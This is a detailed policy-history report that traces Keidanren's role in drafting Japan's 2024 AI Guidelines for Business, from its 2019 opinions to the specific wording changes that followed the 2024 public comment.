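# Keidanren's influence on Japan's 2024 AI Guidelines for Business

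## What the guidelines are and how they were drafted

The AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary guidelines for companies in Japan that develop, provide or use artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 経済産業省) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, 総務省), which oversees telecommunications, issued version 1.0 on 19 April 2024. They have since revised the text. METI's study group discussed a draft of version 1.1 in March 2025, according to 経済産業省's *第6回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025). The METI official 永野 (2025) says in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* that there are usually one or two new versions a year.

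Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is the largest organization of its kind in the country. In April 2023 its members included 1,512 companies, 107 national industry associations and 47 regional economic bodies, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2023). It describes its job as gathering the views of business on major issues and pressing for action on them. It had argued about AI guidelines since 2019, and it sent the ministries comments on their draft in early 2024. When the text was nearly final, one of Keidanren's vice chairs praised the guidelines in front of the officials who had written them. Whether Keidanren had shaped the text is a separate question that depends a good deal on who took part in the drafting and when.

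### Three documents made into one

The ministries merged three older sets of guidelines, which METI named in *Call for Public Comments on Draft AI Guidelines for Business to Open* (2024): MIC's AI R&D Guidelines (2017), MIC's AI Utilization Guidelines (2019), and METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, version 1.1 (January 2022). The 2017 text was only a draft "for international discussion", according to its full title in 総務省・経済産業省's *意見公募要領* (2024). 上河辺's *AIに関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成AIのインパクト* (2023) traces the 2017 text to a proposal that the Japanese minister took to a G7 meeting in April 2016.

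Of the three documents, MIC's set out principles, with explanations, for people who build AI and people who use it. METI's was closer to a manual, with goals for companies to act on and hypothetical examples of how to meet them. The ministries based the merged text on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a Cabinet Office document of March 2019, and took from it the basic values of human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability.

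### What version 1.0 contains

The guidelines address three kinds of company. AI developers build and train models, AI providers put them into products or services, and AI business users use those products or services in their work. The guidelines do not cover people who only supply data or people who use AI outside business, according to MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0”* (2024).

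The same ten guiding principles apply to all three kinds of company. The ministries expect each company to act on seven of them itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. They expect companies to work with the rest of society on the other three, which are education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The wording is often flexible. Under the transparency principle, for example, companies should inform the people affected "to the reasonable extent necessary and technically possible".

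Twelve further items apply to the most advanced AI systems, including cutting-edge foundation models (large general-purpose models) and generative AI. The ministries took these items from the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on common AI rules during Japan's presidency in 2023. Companies should, among other things, assess risks before and after release, publish what a system can and cannot do, and develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made content where technically feasible. Some items concern only developers, so providers and business users follow them only as far as they are relevant.

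The part on building AI governance draws on METI's 2022 guidelines. Managers are to lead a repeating cycle of studying the risks and external conditions, setting goals, and designing, running and evaluating a system for managing AI. The annex covers how to put the guidelines into practice, with explanations for each kind of company, a checklist, hypothetical cases and descriptions of what real companies do. Boston Consulting Group (ボストン コンサルティング グループ), METI's contractor, reproduced several of these descriptions, including those of NEC, Toshiba, Panasonic and Fujitsu, in *令和5年度 デジタル取引環境整備事業* (2024).

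The guidelines are soft law, meaning they set out what the government expects but impose no legal obligations or penalties. Existing statutes, such as those on personal data and intellectual property, still apply to AI. Members of the ministries' panels discussed the guidelines' legal status at their last joint meeting before publication, on 14 March 2024, according to the minutes, 総務省's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）・AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）・AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第3回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2024). Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University had heard companies complain that the draft demanded too much. She answered that the checklists and cases were only examples, and that each company should begin with what it could manage. Shimamura of NEC liked the discretion but pointed out that it allowed a company handling high-risk AI to decide not to follow the guidelines.

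The text also takes a risk-based approach, meaning that a company's effort on safeguards should match how likely and how serious the harm is. According to the summary of the common principles in 総務省・経済産業省's *「AI事業者ガイドライン」案 概要* (2024), each company should build and run AI governance in a way that considers the degree of risk and its own limited resources. A firm that drafts advertising copy with a chatbot can therefore do less than a firm that ranks job applicants with one.

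### From the May 2023 paper to publication

The merger began with the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory panel headed by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. On 26 May 2023 the council finished its "Tentative Summary of AI Issues". According to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the “(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business”* (2024), the council saw a need to consider revising the existing guidelines as generative AI spread. In *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, the METI official 飯野 (2024) summarized the paper's position as promoting AI while putting up "guardrails" against its risks.

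MIC brought the drafting to its standing council, the Conference toward AI Network Society, on 28 June. Officials showed an outline of the new guidelines to members only. One official, Takamura, said that the first aim was to produce something publishable quickly, and that the version ready by the end of the year would probably leave members wanting more debate. He also said that the ministry had not given up on hard law. Drafting would continue by mailing list, with the council in effect always in session. This account comes from the minutes, 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023).

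METI ran a parallel study group under Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo, with a smaller working group for the details. The working group had eleven members, eight of them lawyers, and met in September, October and December 2023. The study group met on 31 October and 15 December 2023, and jointly with MIC's panels on 14 March 2024. Most of the work happened between meetings. ボストン コンサルティング グループ describes informal exchanges, a mailing list and weekly coordination with MIC and its contractor. At the start of the 15 December meeting, METI thanked members for replying to written requests for comment since late June, according to 経済産業省's *第二回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事概要* (2023).

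Outsiders can see little of how the guidelines were drafted. METI withheld the October draft and the list of discussion questions from the public, according to the agenda in 経済産業省's *第一回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン 検討会 議事次第* (2023). For December there is a summary of points that doesn't name the speakers. Members wanted the text to mention consumers and minors, distinguish more clearly between ordinary AI and very large models, and offer some reward to companies that followed the guidelines. They then left the remaining edits to the chair and the ministry's staff. MIC's council also met on 30 October and 20 December. Its summary of the December meeting, 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第26回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第22回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023), records little more than that members discussed the draft.

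Alongside the panels, the ministries consulted about 100 experts, including company staff, researchers and consumer groups, and met with companies that they did not name. JEITA (2023), the association of Japan's electronics and IT industries, listed "cooperation in preparing the AI Guidelines for Business" among its member companies' activities.

The public comment ran from 20 January to 19 February 2024. Anyone could submit opinions in Japanese, each as a separate entry of up to 400 characters. The ministries received 3,947 opinions, probably from a smaller number of people and organisations, since longer comments had to be split up. On 14 March the panels of both ministries met online for ninety minutes to discuss the results and a revised text. Nobody objected to leaving the final edits to the two chairs, Watanabe and MIC's Osamu Sudo. On 19 April the ministries presented version 1.0 to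 the AI Strategy Council and published it.

### Where Keidanren had a seat

Business could reach the text at several points, and Keidanren's formal presence differed a great deal from one to the next.

| Point of access | When | Keidanren office-holders | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Strategy Council | May 2023 and April 2024 | Hiroaki Kitano (April 2023 list) | Member lists, final paper |
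| MIC's council | June 2023 to March 2024 | Nobuhiro Endo, Takahito Tokita | Speakers' names for June and March |
| MIC's AI governance study group | June 2023 to March 2024 | None on the March 2024 list | Same meetings as the council |
| METI's study group and working group | September 2023 to March 2024 | None on the member lists | Summaries, no early drafts |
| Written inquiry to about 100 experts | Before January 2024 | Unknown | No names |
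| Meetings with companies | Before January 2024 | Unknown | No names |
| Public comment | January and February 2024 | Keidanren itself commented | The ministries' published replies |

Endo is the clearest case. 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2023), MIC's member list for June 2023, gives his titles as vice chair of Keidanren and special adviser to NEC. 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2024), the list for the day of publication, gives the same two titles. He attended three of the four meetings, missing the one in October. At the June meeting he spoke first, backed a single guideline, and pressed for a common yardstick so that Japanese rules could work alongside foreign ones. Takamura agreed that the yardstick had to be included somewhere but would not promise how much of it would go into the guideline.

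In March Endo thanked the ministries for a very good document and requested no changes to its wording before publication. He asked that publication be followed by more frequent revisions, talks in the G7 on making national rules compatible, and incentives, such as letting a company declare publicly that it follows the guidelines. At the same meeting, another member, Kitamura, asked for specific words on security requirements before the first edition came out.

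It is unclear whether Endo was speaking for Keidanren. Sudo's reply to him in June mentioned the important role of NEC. 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2026) lists Endo as still on the council in August 2026, by then with only his NEC title. The seat seems to have belonged to him, or to NEC, at least as much as to Keidanren.

Tokita's link is weaker. MIC's member list for the March 2024 meeting, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, identifies him only as president of Fujitsu. Keidanren's *Chairman & Vice Chairs of the Board of Councillors* (2023) lists him as a vice chair. He sent a deputy to the meeting, and the minutes attribute no remarks to the deputy.

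Kitano matters more because he was involved earlier. He was on the AI Strategy Council as head of Sony's research company, according to the council's early member list, 内閣府's *AI戦略会議 構成員名簿*. But a government list from 1 April 2023, 内閣府's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」議長、副議長及び構成員について* (2023), gives his role as head of Keidanren's AI Utilization Strategy task force. That task force published Keidanren's paper on AI, *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (2023), two weeks after the council finished the paper that led to the merger. So the person in charge of Keidanren's AI policy that spring was very likely also helping to write the government's. However, he was one of eight members, and his membership doesn't show what he argued for or whether the others agreed. Tomoko Namba of the internet company DeNA, a Keidanren vice chair at the time, was not on the council, according to both the early list and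 the one for the meeting that received version 1.0, 内閣府's *AI戦略会議 構成員名簿*.

Nobody on METI's side took part under a Keidanren title. Its study group had 18 members, including people from IBM Japan and the AI firms Preferred Networks and rinna, as well as two consumer representatives. MIC's governance study group included staff of NEC, Fujitsu, NTT Data, KDDI, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Business therefore had plenty of access, but mostly through individual companies, whose engineers and lawyers don't necessarily share Keidanren's aims.

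### Agreement and influence

To show that Keidanren influenced the guidelines, one needs evidence that the wording changed after it made a request, or that a decision would otherwise have gone differently. Access of this kind and business-friendly wording are not enough, because officials may already have wanted the same thing, another group may have asked for it, or the G7 may have settled it.

MIC and METI's *Outline of the draft “AI Guidelines for Business”* (2024), from January, summarizes the draft that went out for public comment. It already lists support for companies' voluntary efforts as the first basic concept, and it includes the risk-based approach, all ten principles and the allowance for each company's limited resources. Keidanren's comments on the draft therefore cannot have introduced any of these. If Keidanren influenced them, it did so earlier, through Endo or Kitano, through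 the unnamed companies, or through the positions it had been publishing since 2019.

The evidence for that earlier period is poor. The ministries first published a draft in December 2023, according to their slides, 総務省・経済産業省's *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方について* (2024), so outsiders cannot compare successive versions from the summer and autumn. Keidanren may have won changes then that left no trace, or officials may already have held the positions it wanted. Its influence during the public comment is much easier to judge, because there are dated texts from before and after, and the requests made in between are attributed to named organisations. Even there, a change can have more than one source, since JEITA often asked for the same things as Keidanren.

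## What Keidanren asked for before the draft, 2019 to 2023

Keidanren already had a task force on AI principles in 2018, well before the ministries planned to merge their guidelines. Keidanren's slides from that year list two aims for the group: to put forward Japanese and "Eastern" values abroad, and to make industry's position clear at home. MIC and several academic societies had already published AI principles, mostly from a scholarly point of view, but industry had not yet drawn up its own.

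Keidanren published its *AI Utilization Strategy* on 19 February 2019. The strategy was mainly about preparing Japan to use AI. It included a five-level scale on which companies could place themselves, and plans for training researchers, engineers and ordinary users. It also set out five principles for everyone involved with AI, which Keidanren later summarized for MIC. The first three are to use AI for social goals, to support diversity and inclusion, and to prepare companies and institutions for AI. The fourth is to develop "trusted quality AI", meaning AI that is fair, transparent, secure and respectful of privacy. The fifth is to promote a proper understanding of the technology.

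The ten principles of the 2024 guidelines also include fairness, transparency, security and privacy, but this is weak evidence of influence because nearly every set of AI principles from those years includes them. A more interesting link is Hiroaki Kitano, who attended the Cabinet Office council on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI on 28 February 2019 as its vice chair. The council's minutes list him first as head of Keidanren's task force. The ministries later took the basic values of the 2024 guidelines from the Social Principles. Keidanren was therefore close to the source of these values, although the council also included academics, a doctors' association and several individual companies.

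### The opinion of 30 May 2019

Keidanren's first detailed comments on government guidelines came three months later, when MIC was drafting its AI Utilization Guidelines, one of the three documents the ministries merged in 2024. Kitano, who also sat on MIC's council, presented a short written opinion there on 30 May. According to the minutes (AIネットワーク社会推進会議, *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議 第 12 回 議事概要*, 2019), the opinion responded to a study group meeting on 24 April.

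Keidanren accepted that MIC's text was soft law and would not regulate companies' use of AI, but feared it would still discourage that use because a ministry's documents carry weight in society. It also objected that the text felt like regulation because MIC explained only principles and did not show how to put its basic philosophy into practice. It added that many of the items would not apply in certain fields.

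It then made seven requests. The first was to change the title, because Keidanren thought "AI Utilization Guidelines" could suggest that companies had to satisfy every item whenever they used AI. It proposed calling the document a "consideration of issues". One of its two suggested titles still contained the word "guidelines", but only as something companies might introduce later.

Keidanren also wanted MIC to say which technologies and activities the text covered, since the line between using AI and using ordinary IT was vague. It asked for different categories of company, because many firms build an AI service, sell it and use it in their own business. It also wanted a structure that companies could easily apply to real cases. It asked MIC to separate the minimum that everyone had to keep in mind from items merely recommended in some fields, and to state which items conflict with one another.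 Finally, Keidanren asked MIC to consider encouraging clear contracts between businesses and between businesses and consumers.

### What became of the seven requests

MIC issued the final guidelines on 9 August 2019. The table compares Keidanren's requests with those guidelines and with version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business. The 2024 entries are based on the ministries' outline of version 1.0 and do not cover trade-offs or contracts.

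| Request in May 2019 | MIC's guidelines, August 2019 | Version 1.0, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not call the document guidelines | No, but a new subtitle calls it a "practical reference" | No |
| Make the scope clear | Partly: defines AI and covers only systems that can connect to a network | Partly: makes clear which companies and people it covers |
| Use categories that fit firms with several roles | Partly: a footnote tells such firms to read two documents together | Partly: still divides companies by role, but in a single document |
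| Make the text easy to apply to company cases | Partly: an annex gives examples of measures | Yes: a checklist, hypothetical cases and the practices of real companies |
| Separate minimum items from recommended ones | No, but companies choose which of the ten principles matter to them | No: ten principles for all, and twelve further items for the most advanced systems |
| State the trade-offs | Largely: a footnote points to trade-offs in the annex, which names several | Not compared |
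| Encourage contracts between the parties | No general recommendation in the main text | Not compared |

MIC turned down the request about the title in 2019, and the ministries kept the word "guidelines" in 2024. Keidanren got something on the other points, but the dates make it hard to say how much it influenced those changes. The draft MIC brought to the meeting on 30 May already had a section on scope, the footnote for firms with several roles, and a statement that companies need not attend to all ten principles in every use of AI. MIC's table of contents for an earlier draft, probably the one Keidanren had read, lists no section on scope. Officials may have seen Keidanren's complaints before the meeting, or others may have made the same points in April.

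The change on trade-offs is better evidence. The footnote is missing from the main text of the 30 May draft but appears in the August version. The footnote numbers that JEITA cited in its comments on the June draft fit a text that already contained it, so MIC probably added it within about two weeks of Kitano's presentation. The annex says, for example, that making a model easier to interpret generally reduces its accuracy somewhat, and that keeping more logs for longer makes them harder to protect. Some time after the June draft, MIC added another point Keidanren had raised, that companies should consider the characteristics of their field when choosing principles. Neither change made the guidelines stricter or more lenient in a way that a company would be likely to notice.

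Like Keidanren, JEITA called that summer for categories closer to actual practice and warned of a chilling effect on companies. MIC published its comments along with those of 14 other companies, groups and individuals. JEITA's detailed suggestions included a footnote showing readers where to find the definition of "user", an explanation of what fairness could mean, and a definition of accountability that included identifying who was responsible. MIC's final text includes all three changes. Officials seem to have accepted specific wording more readily than Keidanren's broader objections.

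The 2024 guidelines moved closer to Keidanren's position on some points and further away on one. In 2019 a firm that built AI and used it in its own business had to consult MIC's separate guidelines for developers, which the merger made unnecessary. The checklist and cases also supply the practical help that Keidanren had found missing. But the 2019 text let companies pick the principles relevant to them, while the 2024 guidelines apply the same ten to every company and vary the effort with the risk. The ministries never adopted the short minimum and longer optional list that Keidanren had wanted.

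### Objections to binding rules in Europe

For the next two years Keidanren's most detailed comments on AI rules concerned the European Union, which was planning binding law. In June 2020 it responded to the European Commission's White Paper on AI. As Keidanren later explained to MIC, it thought it was a mistake to regulate future AI by present standards. It regarded AI as a tool whose risk depended on who used it and how, so it said the Commission should define "high-risk applications" or "high-risk operators" instead of "high-risk AI". It also warned that requiring too much human involvement could delay useful applications.

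The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Keidanren commented on more than twenty of its articles that August. Keidanren supported the aim of trustworthy AI and did not ask the EU to drop the law. Its main complaint was that the definitions of prohibited and high-risk AI left too much room for interpretation, which could discourage companies from investing in Europe. It also argued that new legal regulation should be kept to the necessary minimum. It warned that strictly regulating only providers could be counterproductive, and said the Act should make clear that users had responsibilities too.

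Many of the detailed comments follow from that last point. Keidanren wanted providers to be exempt from liability if they had checked the risks to a certain standard and a customer then, without their involvement, turned the product into something prohibited. It opposed letting authorities see source code, citing the Japan-EU trade agreement's ban on demands for it. It suggested rewards for companies with proper codes of conduct, similar to the incentives that Nobuhiro Endo requested at the ministries' meeting in March 2024. It also asked for guidance on how companies should divide responsibility in their contracts, an issue it had raised with MIC in 2019.

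In several of its comments, Keidanren asked the EU for more detail. It wanted examples of what counted as a safety component, transparency guidelines that companies could realistically follow, and a public database of cases that were and were not high-risk. Companies want such detail when they face large fines, so Keidanren may not have wanted the same from voluntary guidelines. However, it had also complained about vagueness in MIC's soft law in 2019.

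On 27 October 2021 a Keidanren official, Yamada, presented these views to MIC. Yamada's slides cover the 2019 strategy and the two European opinions but make no request about Japan's own guidelines. MIC had therefore heard Keidanren's case against broad binding rules almost two years before it began drafting the merged text, though the slides cannot show that it needed persuading.

### The two papers of 2023

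By the time Keidanren published its next paper, on 9 June 2023, ChatGPT had made generative AI a political subject. Keidanren called for "guardrails" to steer the use of AI, and for clear responsibilities throughout what it called the AI ecosystem: developers, service providers and end users. It said developers and providers should not have to make all the effort. It mentioned soft law only in connection with intellectual property, as one option to consider in choosing a suitable legal system, and did not say whether general AI guidelines should be voluntary. Keidanren cannot be credited with introducing "guardrails" to the government's thinking, because the AI Strategy Council had already taken that line in its May paper.

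Keidanren's fullest statement is *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023), published on 17 October, two weeks before METI's study group first met. The first of the three parts of its section on AI governance, on the overall approach, comes closest to supporting binding rules. The English version says that uses of AI that affect human life, human rights or society need "to be appropriately regulated", while other uses should not face excessive restrictions. The Japanese outline uses 規律 (*kiritsu*), a broader word that can mean discipline or a set of rules, instead of 規制 (*kisei*), the word one would expect for government regulation. A Japanese reader could therefore take the sentence to include industry's own rules. Keidanren did not ask for an AI law or rule one out.

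The second part, on the ecosystem, deals with the means. Keidanren advised the government not to rely on legal regulation alone, but to respect companies' voluntary efforts and stay open to norms, market principles and soft law. That wording leaves room for legislation. Keidanren again wanted clear responsibilities for developers, service providers and users, and warned against demands on developers and service providers that were heavy enough to hold back AI.

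Keidanren then said it expected the government to bear this warning in mind when compiling guidelines on the guardrails that companies needed, and to make their content "highly foreseeable and specific". It did not say that the guidelines should be voluntary, perhaps because it took that for granted. Nor did it ask for them to consist of principles, and the word "specific" suggests, if anything, that it wanted more detail than principles provide. Keidanren wanted both freedom and predictability, which can conflict. The flexible wording of version 1.0 on transparency, for example, gives a company plenty of freedom but makes it hard to predict what the ministries would consider enough.

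In the third part, Keidanren worried that Japan's rules, including soft law, would diverge from other countries' rules. It wanted the government to build on the Hiroshima AI Process and play a leading part in coordinating policy internationally, including through the OECD. It also wanted Japan to resist foreign governments' demands for companies' data, algorithms or models.

The timing limits how much influence this paper could have had. METI's working group had already met in September, and officials had a draft by the end of October. Keidanren could still have affected the wording, and its position was public while the drafting continued. But the ministries had decided months earlier to write guidelines, and MIC had divided AI's participants by role as early as 2019.

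### Where Keidanren wanted more from the state

Keidanren wanted the government to take an active role in AI. In *AI Utilization Strategy II*, it criticized the practice of compiling ministries' existing projects and calling the result a strategy, and asked for a central "command center" to set strategy from the top. It also asked the government to help companies obtain GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to spend public money on computing, research and training, and to work with companies on a large Japanese-language database.

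Keidanren asked for a clearer account of when Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets developers train AI on other people's work. It worried that companies using AI might be sued and that Japan's games, anime and manga industries might lose income. It also wanted the government to stop companies from abusing their bargaining power if one or a few came to dominate AI. For education, it wanted schools to teach the ethics and technology of AI, and agreement on when children should use it.

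Keidanren opposed heavy regulation selectively. It was most cautious about general duties on the companies that build and supply AI, many of them its own members, but welcomed state action that would lower their costs, settle legal doubts or restrain dominant rivals.

### Keidanren's preferences before the 2024 draft

The years in brackets are those in which Keidanren took each position.

1. Use voluntary efforts and soft law alongside legislation, and keep any new legal regulation to the necessary minimum (2021, 2023).
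2. Reserve stricter rules for uses of AI that seriously affect people or society, and judge the use instead of the technology (2020, 2023).
3. Do not expect every company to follow every item. Separate the minimum from what is only recommended, and state where items conflict (2019).
4. Share responsibility among developers, providers and users, without excessive demands on the first two (2021, 2023).
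5. Make the scope, definitions and expectations clear and specific, with examples that companies can apply (2019, 2021, 2023).
6. Encourage companies to settle responsibilities by contract, and give them guidance on how to do so (2019, 2021).
7. Keep Japan's rules consistent with those of other countries, and take a leading part in writing international ones (2023).
8. Protect source code, algorithms and other business secrets from forced disclosure (2021, 2023).
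9. Consult industry continually and revise the rules as the technology changes (2020, 2021).
10. Reward companies that adopt proper codes of conduct (2021).
11. Do more as a government on national strategy, computing, data, education, copyright and fair competition (2023).

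## What Keidanren asked for in 2024 and what the ministries changed

The public comment of early 2024 is the only stage at which outsiders can see both what Keidanren asked the ministries to change and how the ministries answered. The ministries' response document, *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方*, reports 441 opinions from 47 companies, associations and other bodies, and 3,506 from individuals. The ministries counted an opinion as an individual's if they could not tell that it came from an organisation.

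Keidanren's concerns differed from those of most commenters. About 60% of the opinions were about copyright, according to the ministries' March summary, and many of these expressed fears that AI would learn from artists' work without permission or imitate their style. Roughly 20% asked for clearer or fuller wording, and the remaining 20% dealt with general AI policy or other matters. All the comments that the ministries attribute to Keidanren concern the text of the guidelines. The ministries don't name Keidanren in any entry on copyright, although it had asked the government to clarify copyright law four months earlier.

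### What the ministries printed

The response document is a long table of comments and replies. The ministries printed only what they considered the main comments, and they often combined several organisations' requests in one entry, with the commenters' names listed below the comments. The entry on the definition of AI, for instance, has four comments and six names, so a reader can't be sure who made which comment.

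Another business federation, the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), commented on the guidelines in a submission dated 19 February 2024. It began with a general worry that the guidelines might hold back industry or regulate it too much. It then reserved its final opinion because it wanted to consider the guidelines together with possible legislation, certification schemes and the way the ministries would run them. It described its detailed comments as points raised by member companies. The ministries printed several of these comments but left out the reservation. They may have cut similar remarks by Keidanren, and Keidanren's comments may also have come from individual members. Only Keidanren's full submission could show whether either is true.

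The ministries' replies also only promise changes, so they are good evidence of what the ministries agreed to but weaker evidence of the exact words in version 1.0. The ministries accepted six requests from entries naming Keidanren. In three cases they printed the new wording, and in the other three they wrote only that they would amend the text. Even printed wording could change, because the March summary and the response document give different wording for the change promised in reply to a comment about sales agents.

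Fourteen entries name Keidanren. Six led to a change and eight did not.

| Request | Others named in the entry | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stakeholders' wishes from the duty to obey local law | JEITA | Changed, new wording printed |
| Explain why providers and business users should tell developers what explanations they need | None | Changed, new wording printed |
| Soften business users' duty to make AI results known | Google, JEITA | Changed, new wording printed |
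| Narrow the clause on manipulating people | Google | Changed, new wording not printed |
| Mark the transparency items as examples | JEITA | Changed, new wording not printed |
| Mark the dataset items in the annex as examples | None | Changed, new wording not printed |
| Show that human involvement is not always needed | JEITA, Microsoft Japan, SAS Institute Japan | Declined, with reasons |
| Revise the item on fair competition | JEITA, Google, one other organisation, individuals | Declined, with reasons |
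| Use a different word for accountability | None | Noted |
| Set out the risks to manage and how to estimate their impact | None | Noted, with a pointer to the annex |
| Revise the definition of AI | JEITA and four other organisations | Noted, with a reason |
| Say more about the benefits of AI and of following the guidelines | JEITA, Japan Association of New Economy | Noted |
| Give more detail on accountability | Four other organisations | Noted |
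| Give examples of environmental measures | AI Governance Association | Noted |

Keidanren was the only organisation named in four of these entries, two of which led to changes. Seven entries named both Keidanren and JEITA. JEITA did about as well by the same count, with eight of its twenty entries leading to changes, so there is no sign here that the ministries favoured Keidanren.

### Local law and stakeholders' wishes

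The clearest case of influence is a sentence about companies that operate across borders. In the December 2023 draft, the ministries wrote that these companies "should" respond in line with local laws and stakeholders' expectations. The comment on this sentence quotes the same words from the January version, so the ministries had not changed them by then.

One sentence in the draft used a single すべき ("should") for both the law and stakeholders' expectations. The draft defined stakeholders as everyone whom the use of AI might affect, directly or indirectly. Read literally, the sentence gave their expectations the same status as a statute.

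Keidanren and JEITA objected that obeying the law differs from meeting stakeholders' expectations, which a company has to judge for itself. They proposed that companies "should" comply with local laws, while a response to stakeholders' requests "is expected" (期待される). The ministries accepted this and printed the proposed sentence, dropping only the word また ("also").

The change made the guidelines slightly more lenient. The ministries already used the weaker "is expected" for education, fair competition and innovation, and now used it for stakeholders too. They also replaced "expectations" with "requests", which arguably means that somebody has to ask first. None of this changed companies' legal obligations, and the rest of the sentence had never been legally binding either.

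The evidence is strong because it includes a draft, a specific request and a reply that repeats the requested words. But it doesn't show whether Keidanren or JEITA wrote the proposal, or whether they agreed on it together.

### Who explains what to whom

The ministries also changed the part of the transparency principle on making AI's behaviour explainable. This change is easier to credit to Keidanren, because the ministries name no one else.

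Under the December draft, companies were to work out what explanations people would want, so that those people would feel satisfied and reassured, and then take the necessary steps. The draft added in two short lines that AI providers were to tell AI developers what explanations were needed, and that AI business users were to tell both developers and providers.

Keidanren asked why the two lines had the companies that buy AI systems explaining things to developers, when one would expect developers to explain their systems to the buyers. The ministries replied that those who receive an explanation must also make clear what they need to know, and promised to spell this out. In the new wording, the recipient shares what it needs so that the party giving the explanation can find out what is wanted.

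The ministries presented the whole passage as an addition, but most of it was already in the December draft, including the two lines that had puzzled Keidanren. Only the clause connecting those lines to their purpose is new. It doesn't reduce anyone's obligations and, if anything, makes it clearer that business users and providers have to act, which fits Keidanren's older view that developers shouldn't bear all the responsibility. But Keidanren had only asked for an explanation, and the ministries gave the one they already had in mind.

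### The other four changes

The change most likely to matter in practice concerns business users. A sentence in the draft said they should tell the stakeholders concerned the result when they used an AI system's output in a business decision. The entry on this sentence lists Google, JEITA and Keidanren. The comments included a request to delete it and another to use the milder language of the transparency principle, under which companies provide information within a reasonable range. The ministries chose the milder language. They also agreed that a business user need only set up a contact point for enquiries "within a reasonable range".

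To follow the draft to the letter, a bank that used AI to help decide on loans would have had to inform the people concerned of each result. Under the new wording, the bank can decide how much information is reasonable. Neither version carries a penalty, so the difference is in what a customer or journalist could fairly accuse the bank of ignoring.

The draft told companies not to develop, provide or use AI that aimed to manipulate people's decisions, cognition or emotions unjustly, or that was "premised on manipulation". The word "unjustly" applied only to the first half, so a critic might have argued that the second half covered ordinary persuasion, such as targeted advertising. One comment proposed adding words such as "at a level people cannot consciously perceive" or "intentionally".

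This comment probably came from Keidanren. The entry names only Keidanren and Google. Its other comment, which asked for softer wording on over-reliance on AI, is probably Google's, because it gives its reason in a phrase that also appears in an entry on deepfakes that names Google but not Keidanren. The ministries answered both comments with one sentence saying they would amend the text. They didn't say which of the suggested words they would use or whether they had accepted both comments, so this is the least certain of the six changes.

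The last two changes are alike. The draft listed information that companies should give their stakeholders, including how they collected and labelled data, how they trained and tested the system, which model it was based on, and what it could and could not do. Keidanren and JEITA asked the ministries to make clear that these were examples, since the right information varies from case to case, and the ministries agreed. The December draft already used "for example" to introduce a similar list under accountability, so the change made the two principles more consistent. It also let a company leave out, say, its labelling methods without appearing to depart from the guidelines.

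Keidanren alone asked for the same treatment of a list of dataset information in the annex, and the ministries again agreed. The change probably made little difference, because each company was free to decide which of the suggested practices to adopt, as the ministries told Google in their reply on the same part of the annex.

### Requests the ministries did not meet

The ministries were firmest about human involvement. The draft told companies to consider involving a person in decisions, instead of leaving them to AI alone, so that the results would be fair. Keidanren and JEITA wanted wording that could not be read as always requiring human involvement. The same sentence appears twice in the entry, once with a reason attached, so the two bodies very likely submitted identical text.

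The ministries kept their wording. They pointed out that the draft required companies only to consider whether a person should be involved, and said that what a company then does can depend on the system, its purpose and the company's resources. Keidanren was worried about the way cautious companies would read that requirement.

Keidanren also asked the ministries to replace the loanword アカウンタビリティ (accountability) in one sentence of the draft with 説明責任, literally "responsibility to explain", to distinguish accountability more clearly from transparency. A footnote in the draft defined the loanword as bearing actual and legal responsibility for AI and putting in place what that requires. Keidanren's reason is hard to follow, because explaining things is closer to what the draft called transparency than bearing responsibility is. The new term might also have suggested that a company had done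 its duty once it had explained what went wrong. The ministries noted the request and promised no change.

The entry contains two different comments on fair competition. The first is that the guidelines should not repeat matters covered by antitrust law. The second is that if the ministries had in mind the manipulation of rankings by algorithms, they should say that algorithms must evaluate fairly. The first comment appears in nearly the same words in two other entries, which list Google and the Asia Internet Coalition Japan but not Keidanren. Keidanren is therefore more likely to have made the second, which would have added to the guidelines instead of cutting them. The ministries answered that they had not been thinking of algorithms and hoped that companies would help keep competition fair so that new businesses could emerge.

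Most of the remaining requests were for more guidance. Only Keidanren asked the ministries to set out which kinds of risk companies should manage and how to estimate their impact. The ministries noted the request and referred to the annex, which describes the risks but doesn't explain how to estimate their impact. Without such an estimate, a company following the risk-based approach has to guess how strong its safeguards should be.

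Keidanren and the AI Governance Association, an industry group, also asked for practical examples of how developers could manage effects on the environment and climate. The entry on accountability has six comments from five organisations. The organisations asked, among other things, what information companies should give, which foreign laws counted as relevant, and whether a company that only uses AI needs a published AI policy. One organisation instead warned that taking complaints about every AI error could become a burden, and suggested telling people in advance that AI makes mistakes. The ministries noted all of these.

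The draft defined AI by quoting an industrial standard that calls it a field of research, and it illustrated an AI model with a straight-line equation. Commenters thought neither was much help in understanding the risks of AI. One comment asked the ministries to say which kinds of AI the guidelines did not cover, much as Keidanren had asked about the boundary between AI and ordinary IT in its May 2019 opinion. The ministries replied that they had included the definition for reference because it came from an international standard.

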